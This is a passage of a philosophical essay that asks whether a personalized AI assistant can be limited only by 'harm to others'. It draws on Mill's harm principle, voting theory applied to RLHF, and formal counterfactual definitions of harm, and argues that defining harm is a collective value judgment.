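# Defining Harm to Third Parties as a Collective Value Judgment

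## Personalized AI and the proposal to limit it only by harm to others

Personalizing an AI system means fitting its behaviour to one user's values and wishes. A chatbot might swear freely with one person and never with another, or argue a conservative case for one and a socialist case for another. People who favour personalization usually add one restriction, the harm limit, which allows a user any output that does not harm third parties. A third party is anyone affected by an output they did not ask for, even if they also use the system. The rule comes from the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in 1859 as a limit on society's power over the individual.

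The rule is appealing largely because it seems to need little agreement. People who will never agree about religion, sex or politics can each have the AI they want, provided nobody uses it to harm anyone else. Whether they agree even on this limit depends on what counts as harm.

### One system for many people

Developers train most chatbots in two stages. A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from people's judgments of its answers. Typically, an annotator recruited by the developer sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that score well.

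If the annotators share a view of what a good answer looks like, the score estimates that view, and stray choices are noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the same procedure serves a different purpose when annotators really disagree. The developer then has to settle their conflict with one score per response. This is aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision by a rule, such as voting.

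Halpern and colleagues also identify the voting rule that the standard method follows. Given unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any response, the method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, would. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, and critics have long complained that the Borda count favours bland options. Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, which changes the voting rule so that responses rank by how many alternatives they beat by majority vote.

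The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and each option wins under a different rule. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Under ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities, the results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the method discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

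The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no better rule removes the difficulty entirely. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking, must put A above B whenever everybody does, and must decide between A and B using only how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's. Reasonable voting methods relax the last condition, as Conitzer and colleagues note, but each has its own drawbacks, and somebody has to choose among them.

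### A system for each user

Personalization seems to remove the problem. Arrow's theorem concerns a single ranking for a group. If each of the 23 voters can have the response they like best, the group needs no ranking or voting rule, and nobody is outvoted. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Position* that training a single system toward an average preference treats the variation among people as noise, when it carries information about what they value. One alternative they describe is a "steerable" model, which can faithfully reflect a given value, culture or school of thought on request.

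Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a January 2023 interview that users should be able to write "a few pages" about their values and how they want the AI to behave, and that the system should then act accordingly, "because it should be your AI". Under this proposal, someone who wants a model that never offends should get one, and so should someone who wants an edgier one. Altman preferred this to having one technology company set the rules. The forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* reproduces part of the interview. In a later interview, excerpted in the technology magazine New Atlas, Altman said, "There's no one set of human values", and so society will agree only on very broad bounds.

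OpenAI took the same position in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which described a future ChatGPT as "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society" and accepted that this would mean allowing outputs that other people, including OpenAI's own staff, might strongly disagree with. Its current approach is similar. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, distinguishes a small set of hard rules that users cannot override from a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, the model should generally comply if a user asks to be insulted, because the policy against abuse is a default, but it should refuse to help with a bomb.

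The request for an insult is an easy case because the person who asks is also the person who suffers. But when a user sends an email, posts an image or publishes a review, it can affect other people, who didn't choose the assistant's settings. The argument that personalization leaves nobody outvoted works only for outputs whose effects stay with the user, and it covers fewer outputs as assistants move from answering questions to acting in the world. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study mostly by researchers at Google, lists several ways in which serving the user can harm others. Users may turn an assistant to malicious ends, amplify their own views online at other people's expense, or outcompete those who have no such assistant. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that assistants should be loyal to their users, but not too loyal.

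### Mill's principle

The harm limit is meant to define when a personalized AI is too loyal to its user, and its wording goes back to Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill held that the "only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over an adult member of a civilised society, against that person's will, "is to prevent harm to others". He ruled out the main alternative justification, writing that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may reason or plead with people who are ruining their lives, but may not force them to change. By power Mill meant both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion", which seemed to him the more oppressive of the two in the England of his time.

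Mill complained that his contemporaries had no recognised test for when government should interfere, so some called on it whenever they saw a good to be done, while others would bear almost any evil sooner than let it act. "People decide according to their personal preferences," he wrote. He also worried about the power of the majority. The English still thought of government as something set over them, but Mill expected that once the majority came to see the government's power as its own, the law would threaten individual liberty as much as public opinion already did. And he opposed everyone who wanted to impose a way of life on others, whether from religious conviction or in the name of social reform. He thought people should be free to live as they like so long as they do no harm, even if their neighbours find their conduct "foolish, perverse, or wrong".

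So harm in Mill's principle has to mean something other than disapproval. If "harm to others" just meant whatever others strongly dislike, the principle would let the majority control the individual, which it was supposed to prevent.

Mill saw that the line would be hard to draw, because almost anything a person does can affect others through its effects on that person. He therefore protected only conduct that affects just the person "directly, and in the first instance", or that affects others with their free and undeceived consent. He excluded children from the principle. He based it on utility in a broad sense, the permanent interests of human beings, and expressly declined to base it on abstract rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* traces how later defenders, including the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart, Joel Feinberg and Joseph Raz, substantially modified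 the principle. It also describes opposing "legal moralists" such as the British judge Patrick Devlin, who held that the immorality of an act by itself gives society some reason to forbid it, though other considerations, including privacy and liberty, may outweigh that reason.

### From the state to the chatbot

Gabriel and colleagues observe that a number of commentators on AI have implicitly appealed to Mill. Very roughly, on this view, users may decide what to do with an AI system unless their use harms someone else. As an example, Gabriel and colleagues quote Altman: "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice". They take harm to mean consequences that injure particular people or set back important interests in which those people have rights. This definition leaves open what rights people have.

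OpenAI was still using the harm-to-others limit in October 2025, when critics attacked its plan to let adults generate erotica with ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported Altman's reply that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world". The news site Futurism quoted more of the same post, including the exception that "we will still not allow things that cause harm to others". By April 2026 the exception was broader. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promised users "very broad latitude" but also committed to preventing catastrophic harm, minimizing "local harms", and avoiding "potential corrosive societal effects", erring on the side of caution where the evidence is uncertain.

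Applying the harm principle to chatbots instead of the state changes how it works. For Mill, harm to others creates a case for interference, which other considerations may still defeat, for instance when enforcement would do more damage than the act. In the AI version, harm tends to settle the matter, since the user cannot have an output that harms others. The definition of harm therefore matters more than it did in *On Liberty*. Harm is also harder for a model to judge than for a court, which can investigate what someone did and what resulted, whereas a model has a request and perhaps some earlier conversation. OpenAI concedes that its models rarely know the user's full situation, intent or later use of what they produce.

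A chatbot's refusal is much milder than a fine or a prison sentence, since the user can write the text by hand or try another company's product. That is a fair reason to worry less about each refusal, but it is less reassuring about the rule itself, because one company's definition of harm applies to all its users at once, and they have no vote on it.

Gabriel and colleagues ask who decides on the harm principle, or any other set of rules for AI, and on what basis. They say that developers now often choose training principles privately, drawing on policy guidelines, legal texts and human rights documents. Asking annotators instead again favors majority views when their answers are aggregated, and may let people in one place decide how a model treats people quite unlike them. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's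 active endorsement. OpenAI took a similar position in 2023, when it wrote that "the challenge is defining what those bounds are" and that many decisions about hard limits should be collective. Its 2026 account of the Model Spec adds that what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" depends on context and on "inherently value-laden decision-making", which is in tension with the claim to be nobody's moral police.

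Disagreement about what counts as harm matters little for some requests. Hardly anyone thinks a user's values entitle them to a working pathogen, and a limit that stopped only such things could rely largely on existing agreement, but ordinary requests are more difficult.

### Four requests

Ana, an invented user, runs a small café and has an assistant that knows her opinions and writes the way she does. In one week she asks it for four things.

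- A cartoon mocking a religion, which she means to post online. Believers who come across it will feel insulted, and some will say that it injures them whether they look at it or not.
- A letter ending all contact with her brother. He will be miserable, possibly for years.
- An advertising plan to win over the customers of another café nearby. If the plan works, the owner loses income and may have to close.
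- Persuasive messages to her neighbours, a different one for each, before a local vote on closing their street to cars. Those who want the street open may lose because of them, and some who read them may resent having an AI work on them.

Each of these displeases someone who did not ask for it, and the last two are close to cases that Gabriel and colleagues list as serving the user at others' expense. Yet none of the four obviously breaks the kind of hard rule OpenAI describes. Those rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and illegality, though a cartoon like Ana's is a crime in some countries. Altman's broader 2026 wording could cover all four. The brother and the rival owner might count as suffering "local harms", and a flood of mocking cartoons or tailored campaign messages might well be a "corrosive societal effect".

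Ana would say that she is harming nobody. The believers, the brother, the owner and the neighbours could each say that she is harming them, and arguably neither her word nor theirs can settle it. That leaves the questions of which of these effects are harms and who decides.

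## Why neither the user nor the affected person can decide what counts as harm

Six premises make up the argument against letting either Ana or the people affected decide whether her cartoon, letter, advertising plan and campaign messages do harm.

1. A harm limit must sort the effects of an act on other people into those that count as harm and those that do not.
2. Nearly every act has some effect that somebody dislikes.
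3. If the user does the sorting, the limit restrains no one.
4. If each affected person does the sorting, everyone who objects has a veto.
5. So the limit needs a common standard, a definition of harm that binds the user and the affected person alike, whatever each prefers.
6. People with different values would choose different standards.

The conclusion is that fixing the standard is a collective value judgment.

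Few people would dispute the first two premises. A limit must count some unwelcome effects or it would forbid nothing, but if it counted all of them it would forbid nearly everything. Early critics pressed this point against Mill. Hart summed up their complaint as "No man is an island", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took it seriously enough to rely on the idea of conduct that concerns only oneself only in the case of sexual morality.

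In 1979 a British government committee on obscenity, chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams, endorsed the condition that the law should suppress no conduct unless it harms someone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) that the effect of this condition depends on what counts as harm. If only physical and financial damage to particular people counts, the condition rules out laws that almost everyone accepts, such as limits on private use of the sea shore. If distress and annoyance count too, it rules out almost no laws, because any conduct that a democracy is likely to ban annoys somebody. And if damage to the cultural environment counts, the condition can't settle the argument about pornography, because opponents of pornography say that it does exactly that damage.

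### The user's word

Suppose Ana decides what counts as harm. She concludes that the other café owner's lost income is ordinary competition and that her brother will get over it, so the assistant produces everything she asked for. A more scrupulous user might decide that the letter would be cruel and never send it, but she would have held back even without a harm limit. The limit matters only when a user wants an output and either thinks it harmless or doesn't care, and in those cases it won't block the output if the user decides what counts as harm.

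Users could instead define harm in advance, perhaps in the few pages about their values that Altman imagined. This would help, since people often set stricter rules when calm than they follow when angry. But third parties would still get only as much protection as each user chose to write down. Whether the same letter counted as harmful would depend on which sister sent it, and a user who wrote that only broken bones count as harm would be free to do nearly anything else.

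### A veto for everyone affected

The opposite rule lets the affected person decide whether an effect is harm, so a single objection is enough to rule out an output. Suppose an output reaches *n* people and each independently objects with probability *p*. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100, and 0.7% for 500, which is a small audience for an online post. If people are more tolerant, the same problem arises with a larger audience. When *p* is 0.1%, the chance that nobody objects is 61% for 500 people but under 1% for 5,000.

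The calculation assumes that people object independently, but they often don't. Suppose the 500 people belong to ten congregations of 50, and the members of each congregation always object together, 1% of the time. Each person is as likely to object as before, but there are now only ten separate chances of an objection, so nobody objects to the output 90% of the time. The result of under 1% therefore exaggerates the problem when people object in groups.

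However, 1% is too low for the outputs that people argue about. A congregation is much more likely than that to object to a cartoon that mocks its god. People would also object more often if an objection could block an output. The other café owner would have a reason to call every one of Ana's advertisements harmful, and one determined objector would be enough to block them, however many people didn't mind. Every user is also a third party to other people's outputs, so Ana could block the owner's advertisements too, along with any reply her neighbours wrote to her campaign. Each of them would have an AI that fit their own values but could do little that affected anyone else.

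Combining the two judgments doesn't help. If an effect counts as harm only when the user agrees, the user can refuse to agree. If it counts whenever either of them thinks so, the affected person can still veto any output. Bargaining over each output doesn't settle the question either, because who has to pay whom depends on whether the output was a harm in the first place.

### Weighing objections instead

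A less drastic rule would weigh objections against what the user gains. The philosopher R. M. Hare's view of harm suits this approach. He held that to harm someone is to act against their interests, which means preventing some desire of theirs from being fulfilled. On his account, people desire whatever they would try to do, get or keep, other things being equal.

The philosopher C. L. Ten examined the consequences of this view in the discussion of Mill that appears on The Victorian Web as *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*. If a fanatical Nazi wants all Jews dead, then on Hare's definition a Jew who bothers nobody harms the Nazi by staying alive, and the more fanatical the Nazi, the greater the harm. Killing the Jew would harm the Jew far more, so weighing the harms normally protects him. Hare accepted that a strong enough desire would win, but thought that no such case would arise in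 real life. Ten allowed that Hare might be right about extermination but was much less confident about milder cases, in which a majority wants a minority to have fewer rights or to leave the country. There the result would depend on how strongly people felt and how many they were. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that one can hold the strength of everyone's feelings fixed and add people to the majority until its wishes prevail.

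Weighing is also a form of aggregation, so a harm limit that worked this way would bring back what personalization was supposed to avoid. A user would have less freedom as more people disliked their way of life.

On Ten's reading, Mill avoided this by refusing to count disapproval at all. He thought other people's disgust at someone's conduct does no harm, so there is nothing to weigh against the value of liberty. In *On Liberty*, the question of the general welfare arises only after conduct has damaged other people's interests.

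### Leaving some objections out

Mill's move suggests the most promising way to avoid the veto. If a test could discard illegitimate objections without taking sides in moral disputes, each affected person could still decide what counts as harm in the remaining cases. Utilitarians have looked for such a test because they want society to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible but want to exclude sadistic preferences.

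In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", reprinted in Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi proposed limits on which preferences should count morally. He first replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Then, in a section called "Exclusion of antisocial preferences" (p. 56), he excluded some of these too, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Moral commitments rest on goodwill towards other people, he argued, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another out of spite. A spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of their personality.

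Harsanyi used the test to decide which preferences to add up, but it would also apply to deciding who should have a veto. A neighbour who objected to Ana's messages purely out of spite would have no say in whether they were harmful.

Sen and Williams concluded that Harsanyi's reason for excluding antisocial preferences was a simple moral one, which no "purely formal constraint" could capture. A preference isn't antisocial just because satisfying it frustrates someone else, since that is true of every competitor's wish to win. Nor is it antisocial just because it opposes other people's preferences, since Harsanyi's own objection to envy opposes the preferences of envious people. Harsanyi came close to admitting this in a footnote. He credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with a general distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, regretted that Nelson gave no clear formal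 criterion for it, and left the problem for another occasion.

Harsanyi later held, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), that a measure of social utility should leave out all "external preferences", whether or not they are malicious. This changes the result for Ana's cartoon. A believer who bears her no ill will but grieves that she mocks God has a preference that the earlier test counts and the later one excludes, even though the believer's feelings are the same.

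The term "external preferences" comes from Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which defines it on pages 234–235 and returns to it on pages 275–276. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about which goods and opportunities other people get. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant may favour a segregated law school to get a better chance of a place, which is a personal preference, or because they despise black people and want them kept out, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that only personal preferences should count.

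To defend this, Dworkin imagined a community that resolves to give everybody's preferences equal weight. Many of its members adore one woman, Sarah, and want her preferences to count double. If the community counts that wish too, Sarah gets much more than other people, almost as if the rules had favoured her from the start. He made the same point about a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Anyone who thinks everybody's preferences deserve equal weight must think the Nazi's theory false, and can't consistently work to fulfil his wish as they would any other.

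Hart replied that leaving out external preferences fails to treat the people who hold them as equals, since it ignores part of what they want. Chang adds that counting them involves no strict contradiction. A utilitarian can believe that a political theory is false, argue against it, and still count the disappointment of those who believe it, though this makes the utilitarian something of a pollster for views they reject. Leaving out external preferences also excludes more than the Nazi example suggests, because it covers every political preference that isn't utilitarian, including the wish for a more equal society on other grounds. Chang ultimately keeps Dworkin's distinction but defends it by appeal to liberal principles.

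That seems a good defence. Most people in liberal societies would probably agree that a neighbour's contempt is no reason to restrict anyone. But liberals and their opponents disagree about whether people should be free to live in ways their neighbours despise. Someone who thinks a community may protect what it holds sacred will not accept a definition of harm that disregards the wish to protect it from the start.

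Even people who accept the distinction will find it hard to apply. Chang notes that Dworkin never says what counts as a "good". If living in a town where nobody mocks God is a good the believer enjoys, the objection to the cartoon becomes a personal preference. Dworkin faced a similar problem with the public display of pornography. People who dislike it may disapprove of those who buy it, but they may also want to protect their own attitudes to sex or those they hope their children will have. Dworkin thought our vocabulary for motives is too crude to separate these. He would allow restrictions on display that do no serious damage to the people restricted, and he expected reasonable and honest officials to disagree about which damage is serious. Officials would therefore still have to make a contested judgment and apply it to everybody.

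The other difficulty is that most of the people in Ana's examples want something for themselves. Her brother wants his sister, the café owner wants customers, and some of her neighbours want to drive down their own street. None of these wishes is malicious, or external in Dworkin's sense. Even if a test removed nine objections in ten, cutting the chance of an objection from 1% to 0.1%, an output that reached 5,000 people would still almost always be vetoed, on the earlier figures. To remove the veto, the test would also have to exclude some objections that are sincere, personal and well founded in fact, on the ground that the objector has no claim to what they want. A theory of what people may claim could provide that ground, but it would be a common standard. Such a theory might give each person a private sphere of choices that belong to them alone, although Sen proved in 1970 that even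 small spheres of this kind can lead to outcomes that everybody would prefer to avoid.

### Agreement on the worst cases

The premise that people with different values would choose different standards can seem exaggerated, since everyone agrees that murder and theft are harmful. Hart had argued that no society can survive without some rules that restrict violence, govern property and make promises binding. Ten drew on this agreement and Hart's argument to define harm as breaking the rules, or weakening the institutions, that a society needs to survive. Ten thought this definition covered most of Mill's examples and could apply in every society.

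He also saw its limits. A society needs property rules, but it can survive with private or public ownership of industry, and even with rules that unfairly bar some groups from owning certain things. People can therefore agree that theft is harmful but still disagree about what belongs to whom.

Philosophers who have tried to define harm more fully disagree widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg considered and gave up the hope for a "purely empirical" concept, which people of any outlook could apply without a moral argument. Raz defined harming a person as diminishing their prospects. On that definition, a believer whom Ana's cartoon upsets for an afternoon has probably suffered no harm, because their prospects are unchanged. But if harm is a setback to a person's interests, and those interests consist in pleasure and the absence of pain, the same believer has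 suffered a small harm.

Some disagreements about harm are factual, and research could settle them. The Williams committee asked whether pornography increases violent crime and found no persuasive evidence that it does. Good evidence of such an effect would have given people with very different views of pornography the same reason to restrict it. Facts can't settle whether distress at what other people read is a harm in its own right. The committee rejected that idea on moral grounds, because accepting it would mean "denying any substantive individual liberty at all".

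Developers could try to stay out of these disputes by limiting harm to the cases that everyone accepts. That may well be the best policy for many kinds of request, but it is not neutral, because developers would still be deciding that what happened to the believer, the brother and the café owner was not harm, whether or not those people agree.

### Three meanings of "collective"

Calling the choice of a standard a collective value judgment may mean only that the standard binds everyone. The first five premises establish that much, unless the people concerned can settle each case some other way, such as by bargaining. But these premises don't establish where the standard should come from. If one employee of an AI company wrote a definition alone, and the company applied it to all its users and to everyone their outputs reach, that definition would be collective in this sense.

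"Collective" may also mean that the standard imposes on everyone values that some of them reject. If people's values differ in ways that affect how they would define harm, the premises, including the sixth, show only that some people will live under a standard they would not have chosen. Someone can prefer a different definition and still think this one reasonable.

In its strongest sense, "collective" means that the standard must come from aggregating people's judgments. None of the six premises supports this. A standard set by a court, a constitution, a religious tradition, a company or a coin toss would also bind everyone and embody values that some people reject. The argument therefore needs a further premise, for example that nobody should have to obey a disputed standard unless their judgment counted as much as everyone else's in setting it.

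Many democrats believe something like this, and Altman appeals to the same feeling when he says that OpenAI is not the "elected" moral police. But it is a substantive claim about legitimate authority, and some of the harm principle's best-known defenders would reject it. Mill wanted the principle to protect people from majorities. Dworkin thought of rights as trumps that individuals hold against the community's overall preferences, and on his view a definition of harm made by adding up everyone's preferences could be unjust because of the preferences it included. Gabriel and colleagues want fair deliberation and people's active endorsement, both of which differ from counting preferences.

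Anyone who accepts the further premise has to decide whether to count what people want or what they think the rule should be, because the two can differ. Suppose that 300 of 500 people want Ana's cartoon taken down, but 200 of those 300 believe that an insult to religion should never count as harm, as do the 200 who don't mind the cartoon. They would vote 300 to 200 to take the cartoon down, but 400 to 100 for a standard that permits it.

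## Harm defined as being made worse off

People could accept a common standard much more easily if harm were a matter of fact. A doctor can tell whether an arm is broken without asking about the patient's religion or politics. If harm were like that, Ana and the people affected by her letter and advertisements could look at the effects and agree on whether she had harmed anyone, however much their values differed, and nobody would need to vote on what harm means.

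Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, uses tests proposed by the philosopher Ben Bradley to discuss what a definition of harm should be like. It should fit the clear cases without presupposing that harming is wrong or relying on any particular theory of what makes a life go well. Attempts at such a definition usually define harm by how well off people are.

### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise

On the simplest definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin calls this the "historical view", and it gives the right answer for most punches and thefts. It goes wrong when a person's situation was about to improve. *The harm principle* (Holtug, 2002) describes someone whose pain would have ended if another person had not acted to prolong it. The victim is in no more pain than before, yet the other person has clearly harmed them.

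The standard view among philosophers today therefore compares a person's actual situation with a different baseline. On this counterfactual account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This gives the right answer in the pain case, but it counts too much as harm. Someone who decides not to invite a friend on a cruise leaves the friend worse off than if they had been invited, yet few people would call that harm. The account also excludes some acts that seem harmful. Folland (2022), in *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm*, imagines a robber who takes a homeless person's few belongings while an accomplice stands ready to do the same if the robber doesn't. The victim would have been no better off if the robber had not acted, so on this account the robber does no harm. Philosophers still disagree about the baseline, and a more recent article, *What it means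 for an event to harm*, returns to a historical one.

Shiffrin drops the comparison and defines harm as a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes substantially with their will. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm even if they have no will, and that someone who breaks your arm while you are unconscious harms you without interfering with your will. Not every such clash is a harm, either, because a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud thwarts the child's will without harming the child. Defining harm by the will would also bring back part of the veto, because how badly an outcome clashes with someone's will depends on what they want.

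On a broader non-comparative account, people suffer harm when they are below the threshold for any ingredient of a good life, such as health or friendship. Someone has to choose the ingredients and the thresholds. Shiffrin thinks a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm, while Rabenberg thinks the loss does a little harm. He suggests that her answer may reflect an egalitarian conviction, since she is troubled by the idea that taking undeserved wealth from the rich to achieve equality necessarily harms them. If he is right, their disagreement about harm is partly a disagreement about redistribution.

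### A lukewarm reference

Tom, another invented character, used to work in Ana's café and has applied for a job at a hotel. The hotel asks Ana for a reference, and she asks her assistant to write an honest but lukewarm one. Everyone agrees that Tom has a 40% chance of getting the job if Ana sends nothing, 55% with the lukewarm reference, and 80% with a generous one that stretches the truth.

The lukewarm reference leaves Tom 15 points better off than no reference would and 25 points worse off than the generous one would. Both answers are correct, so we can't choose between them by gathering more evidence.

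The counterfactual account does seem to settle which comparison to use, since it compares Tom's position with what would otherwise have happened. Another critic, Jonas, had argued that a sugary childhood diet is harmful next to fresh fruit and good protein but not next to near-starvation. Folland replies that we don't get to choose the comparison, although we may not know what the child would otherwise have eaten. So if Ana would otherwise have ignored the hotel's email, her letter helps Tom, and if she would otherwise have written the generous one, it harms him. That answer is factual, but it makes a poor rule, because the same letter would be harmless from an employer who never bothers with references and harmful from a kind one.

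The counterfactual account gives worse results for an AI system. If the assistant refused, Ana would probably write the letter herself or use another company's chatbot, and Tom would be no better off. So on this account the assistant does Tom no harm, just as Folland's robber does the victim no harm when an accomplice is waiting. The same goes for nearly anything a user could easily get some other way, including a letter full of lies.

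A developer could avoid this by fixing the baseline in advance. Giving no reference is a natural baseline if Ana owes Tom nothing. If employers owe their former staff a fair reference, the honest letter is the baseline, and Tom neither gains nor loses. The generous letter seems a bad baseline because Ana doesn't owe it to Tom to stretch the truth. These arguments are sensible, but they all depend on what Ana owes Tom, and a definition without moral terms was supposed to leave that out. Raz's definition of harm as diminished prospects needs a baseline too.

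Setting a threshold for a decent chance doesn't help either. If the threshold is 50%, Tom is above it and the letter does him no harm, but if it is 60%, he is below it, even though the letter improved his chances. Measuring Tom's welfare by his chance of getting the job also assumes that the job would be good for him. If hotel work would make him miserable, the generous letter might be the worst of the three by a measure of pleasure.

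### A formula for harm

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to use. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a system that compares only survival rates can't distinguish them. But the second treatment kills some people who would have recovered without it.

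Their definition captures this difference:

harm = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))]

*U* measures how well off the person is, and the default is an action the system could have taken instead. E averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Because of the max, only losses count, and gains can't cancel them. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, because 20% of patients die under the second and half of those would have recovered without treatment.

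Richens and colleagues then give expected harm extra weight when a system chooses between actions. They tested this on trial data for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, again with no treatment as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one had 90% less expected harm and was only 2% less effective. A definition like this is useful where people agree on the default, as they probably would here.

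In Tom's case the formula gives 0 if the default is no reference and 25 points if it is the generous one, but it doesn't determine which default to use. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, but they offer no general method for choosing the default and leave it to whoever applies the definition. Their own choices often depend on duties. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping a set of golf clubs that he would have liked, because she has no ethical obligation to give them to him, so the default is that he goes without. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that he gets them, and she harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a doctor harms a patient by failing to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, but a passer-by with no duty of care doesn't harm the patient by doing nothing.

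Richens and colleagues think two of their other cases need different measures of harm, although the cases have the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a second thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob because he would otherwise die under torture. They want to say that the first thief harms Bob but that the shooter, in the morally relevant sense, does not. So they ignore the prevented theft when they measure the harm in the first case, but include the prevented death under torture in the second.

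Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an act harms a person if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than some alternative. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the harm as the lower of the default and the alternative, minus the actual outcome. The default need not match anything that could have happened. If references in Ana's trade usually give people like Tom a 60% chance, and a developer takes that as the default, the lukewarm letter harms him by 5 points.

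In some of their examples, the default depends on custom. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. What people usually do is a fact, but using it as the default treats it as acceptable. If employers in some town always gave bad references to staff who had joined a union, a default based on local custom would imply that another such reference did no harm.

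Somebody also has to decide which alternatives were possible. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, the driver. The fence injures him less badly than the crash would have. If the only options were the fence and the crash, the car harmed Bob but did him no "strict harm", because the alternative was worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he really could have swerved clear, it did him strict harm. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is meant to state this dispute precisely, not to resolve it. They add that "reasonable people can disagree" about the default and regard the flexibility as a merit.

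Taking the default as given is useful for some purposes. Two people who agree on the default, the options and the measure of well-being will calculate the same harm, and if their figures differ, they can find out why. Later work still takes the baseline as given. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer about the harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause, always relative to a baseline decision. To set a harm limit, someone would have to choose that baseline for every kind of request.

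### Whether the harm principle needs a definition

Holtug considered definitions of harm in terms of welfare, including ones based on its quantity or quality, and drew the stronger conclusion that none of them makes the harm principle plausible.

Under the historical account, the state has no ground for stopping someone who prolongs another person's pain. If the baseline is normal human welfare, the state has no ground for stopping someone who takes a great deal from a well-off person but leaves them at or above the norm. The counterfactual account is too broad, since it gives the state a possible reason to act against the person who didn't invite a friend on the cruise. A definition in terms of welfare also has trouble excluding offence, because offended people are normally in an unpleasant state of mind. Holtug thought that adding moral terms to the definition did not rescue the principle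 either.

Folland replies that most of these cases are problems for the definitions of harm rather than for Mill's principle. The principle allows other considerations to override the case for interference, so someone could accept that the missing invitation is a harm and still say that the state should not act, perhaps because acting would waste public resources. Folland accepts that the robber with the accomplice is a counterexample to the principle combined with the counterfactual account, but blames the account. People widely agree that the robber does harm and that the cruise passenger does not. Folland thinks such shared judgments are enough to use the principle while the debate about definitions continues, just as people use principles that mention knowledge or personal identity without an agreed theory of either. Where people disagree about whether something is harmful, they often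 also disagree about whether the state may interfere, as one would expect if the principle were right.

This is a good defence of the principle as a claim about the state, but it works less well for the harm limit on AI, where harm is enough to block an output. If a developer adopted the counterfactual account, the missing invitation would count as a harm, and the assistant would have to refuse to help Ana write a guest list that left somebody out.

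The shared judgments are more useful, since a developer can rely on them to make an assistant refuse to help with a robbery without needing a theory of harm. But they don't settle the case of Tom's reference, and a developer can't leave hard cases open as philosophers can, because the assistant either writes the text or doesn't. Folland's approach therefore avoids a contested value judgment only in the core cases.

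### Needs instead of feelings

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, agree with Folland that the harm principle does not require a complete theory of harm. But they think we learn little from it unless we can systematically separate harmful from harmless conduct. They call this the "scope problem". A definition has to cover the clear cases of harm without making other people's outrage, or the bigotry an act expresses, a reason for coercion.

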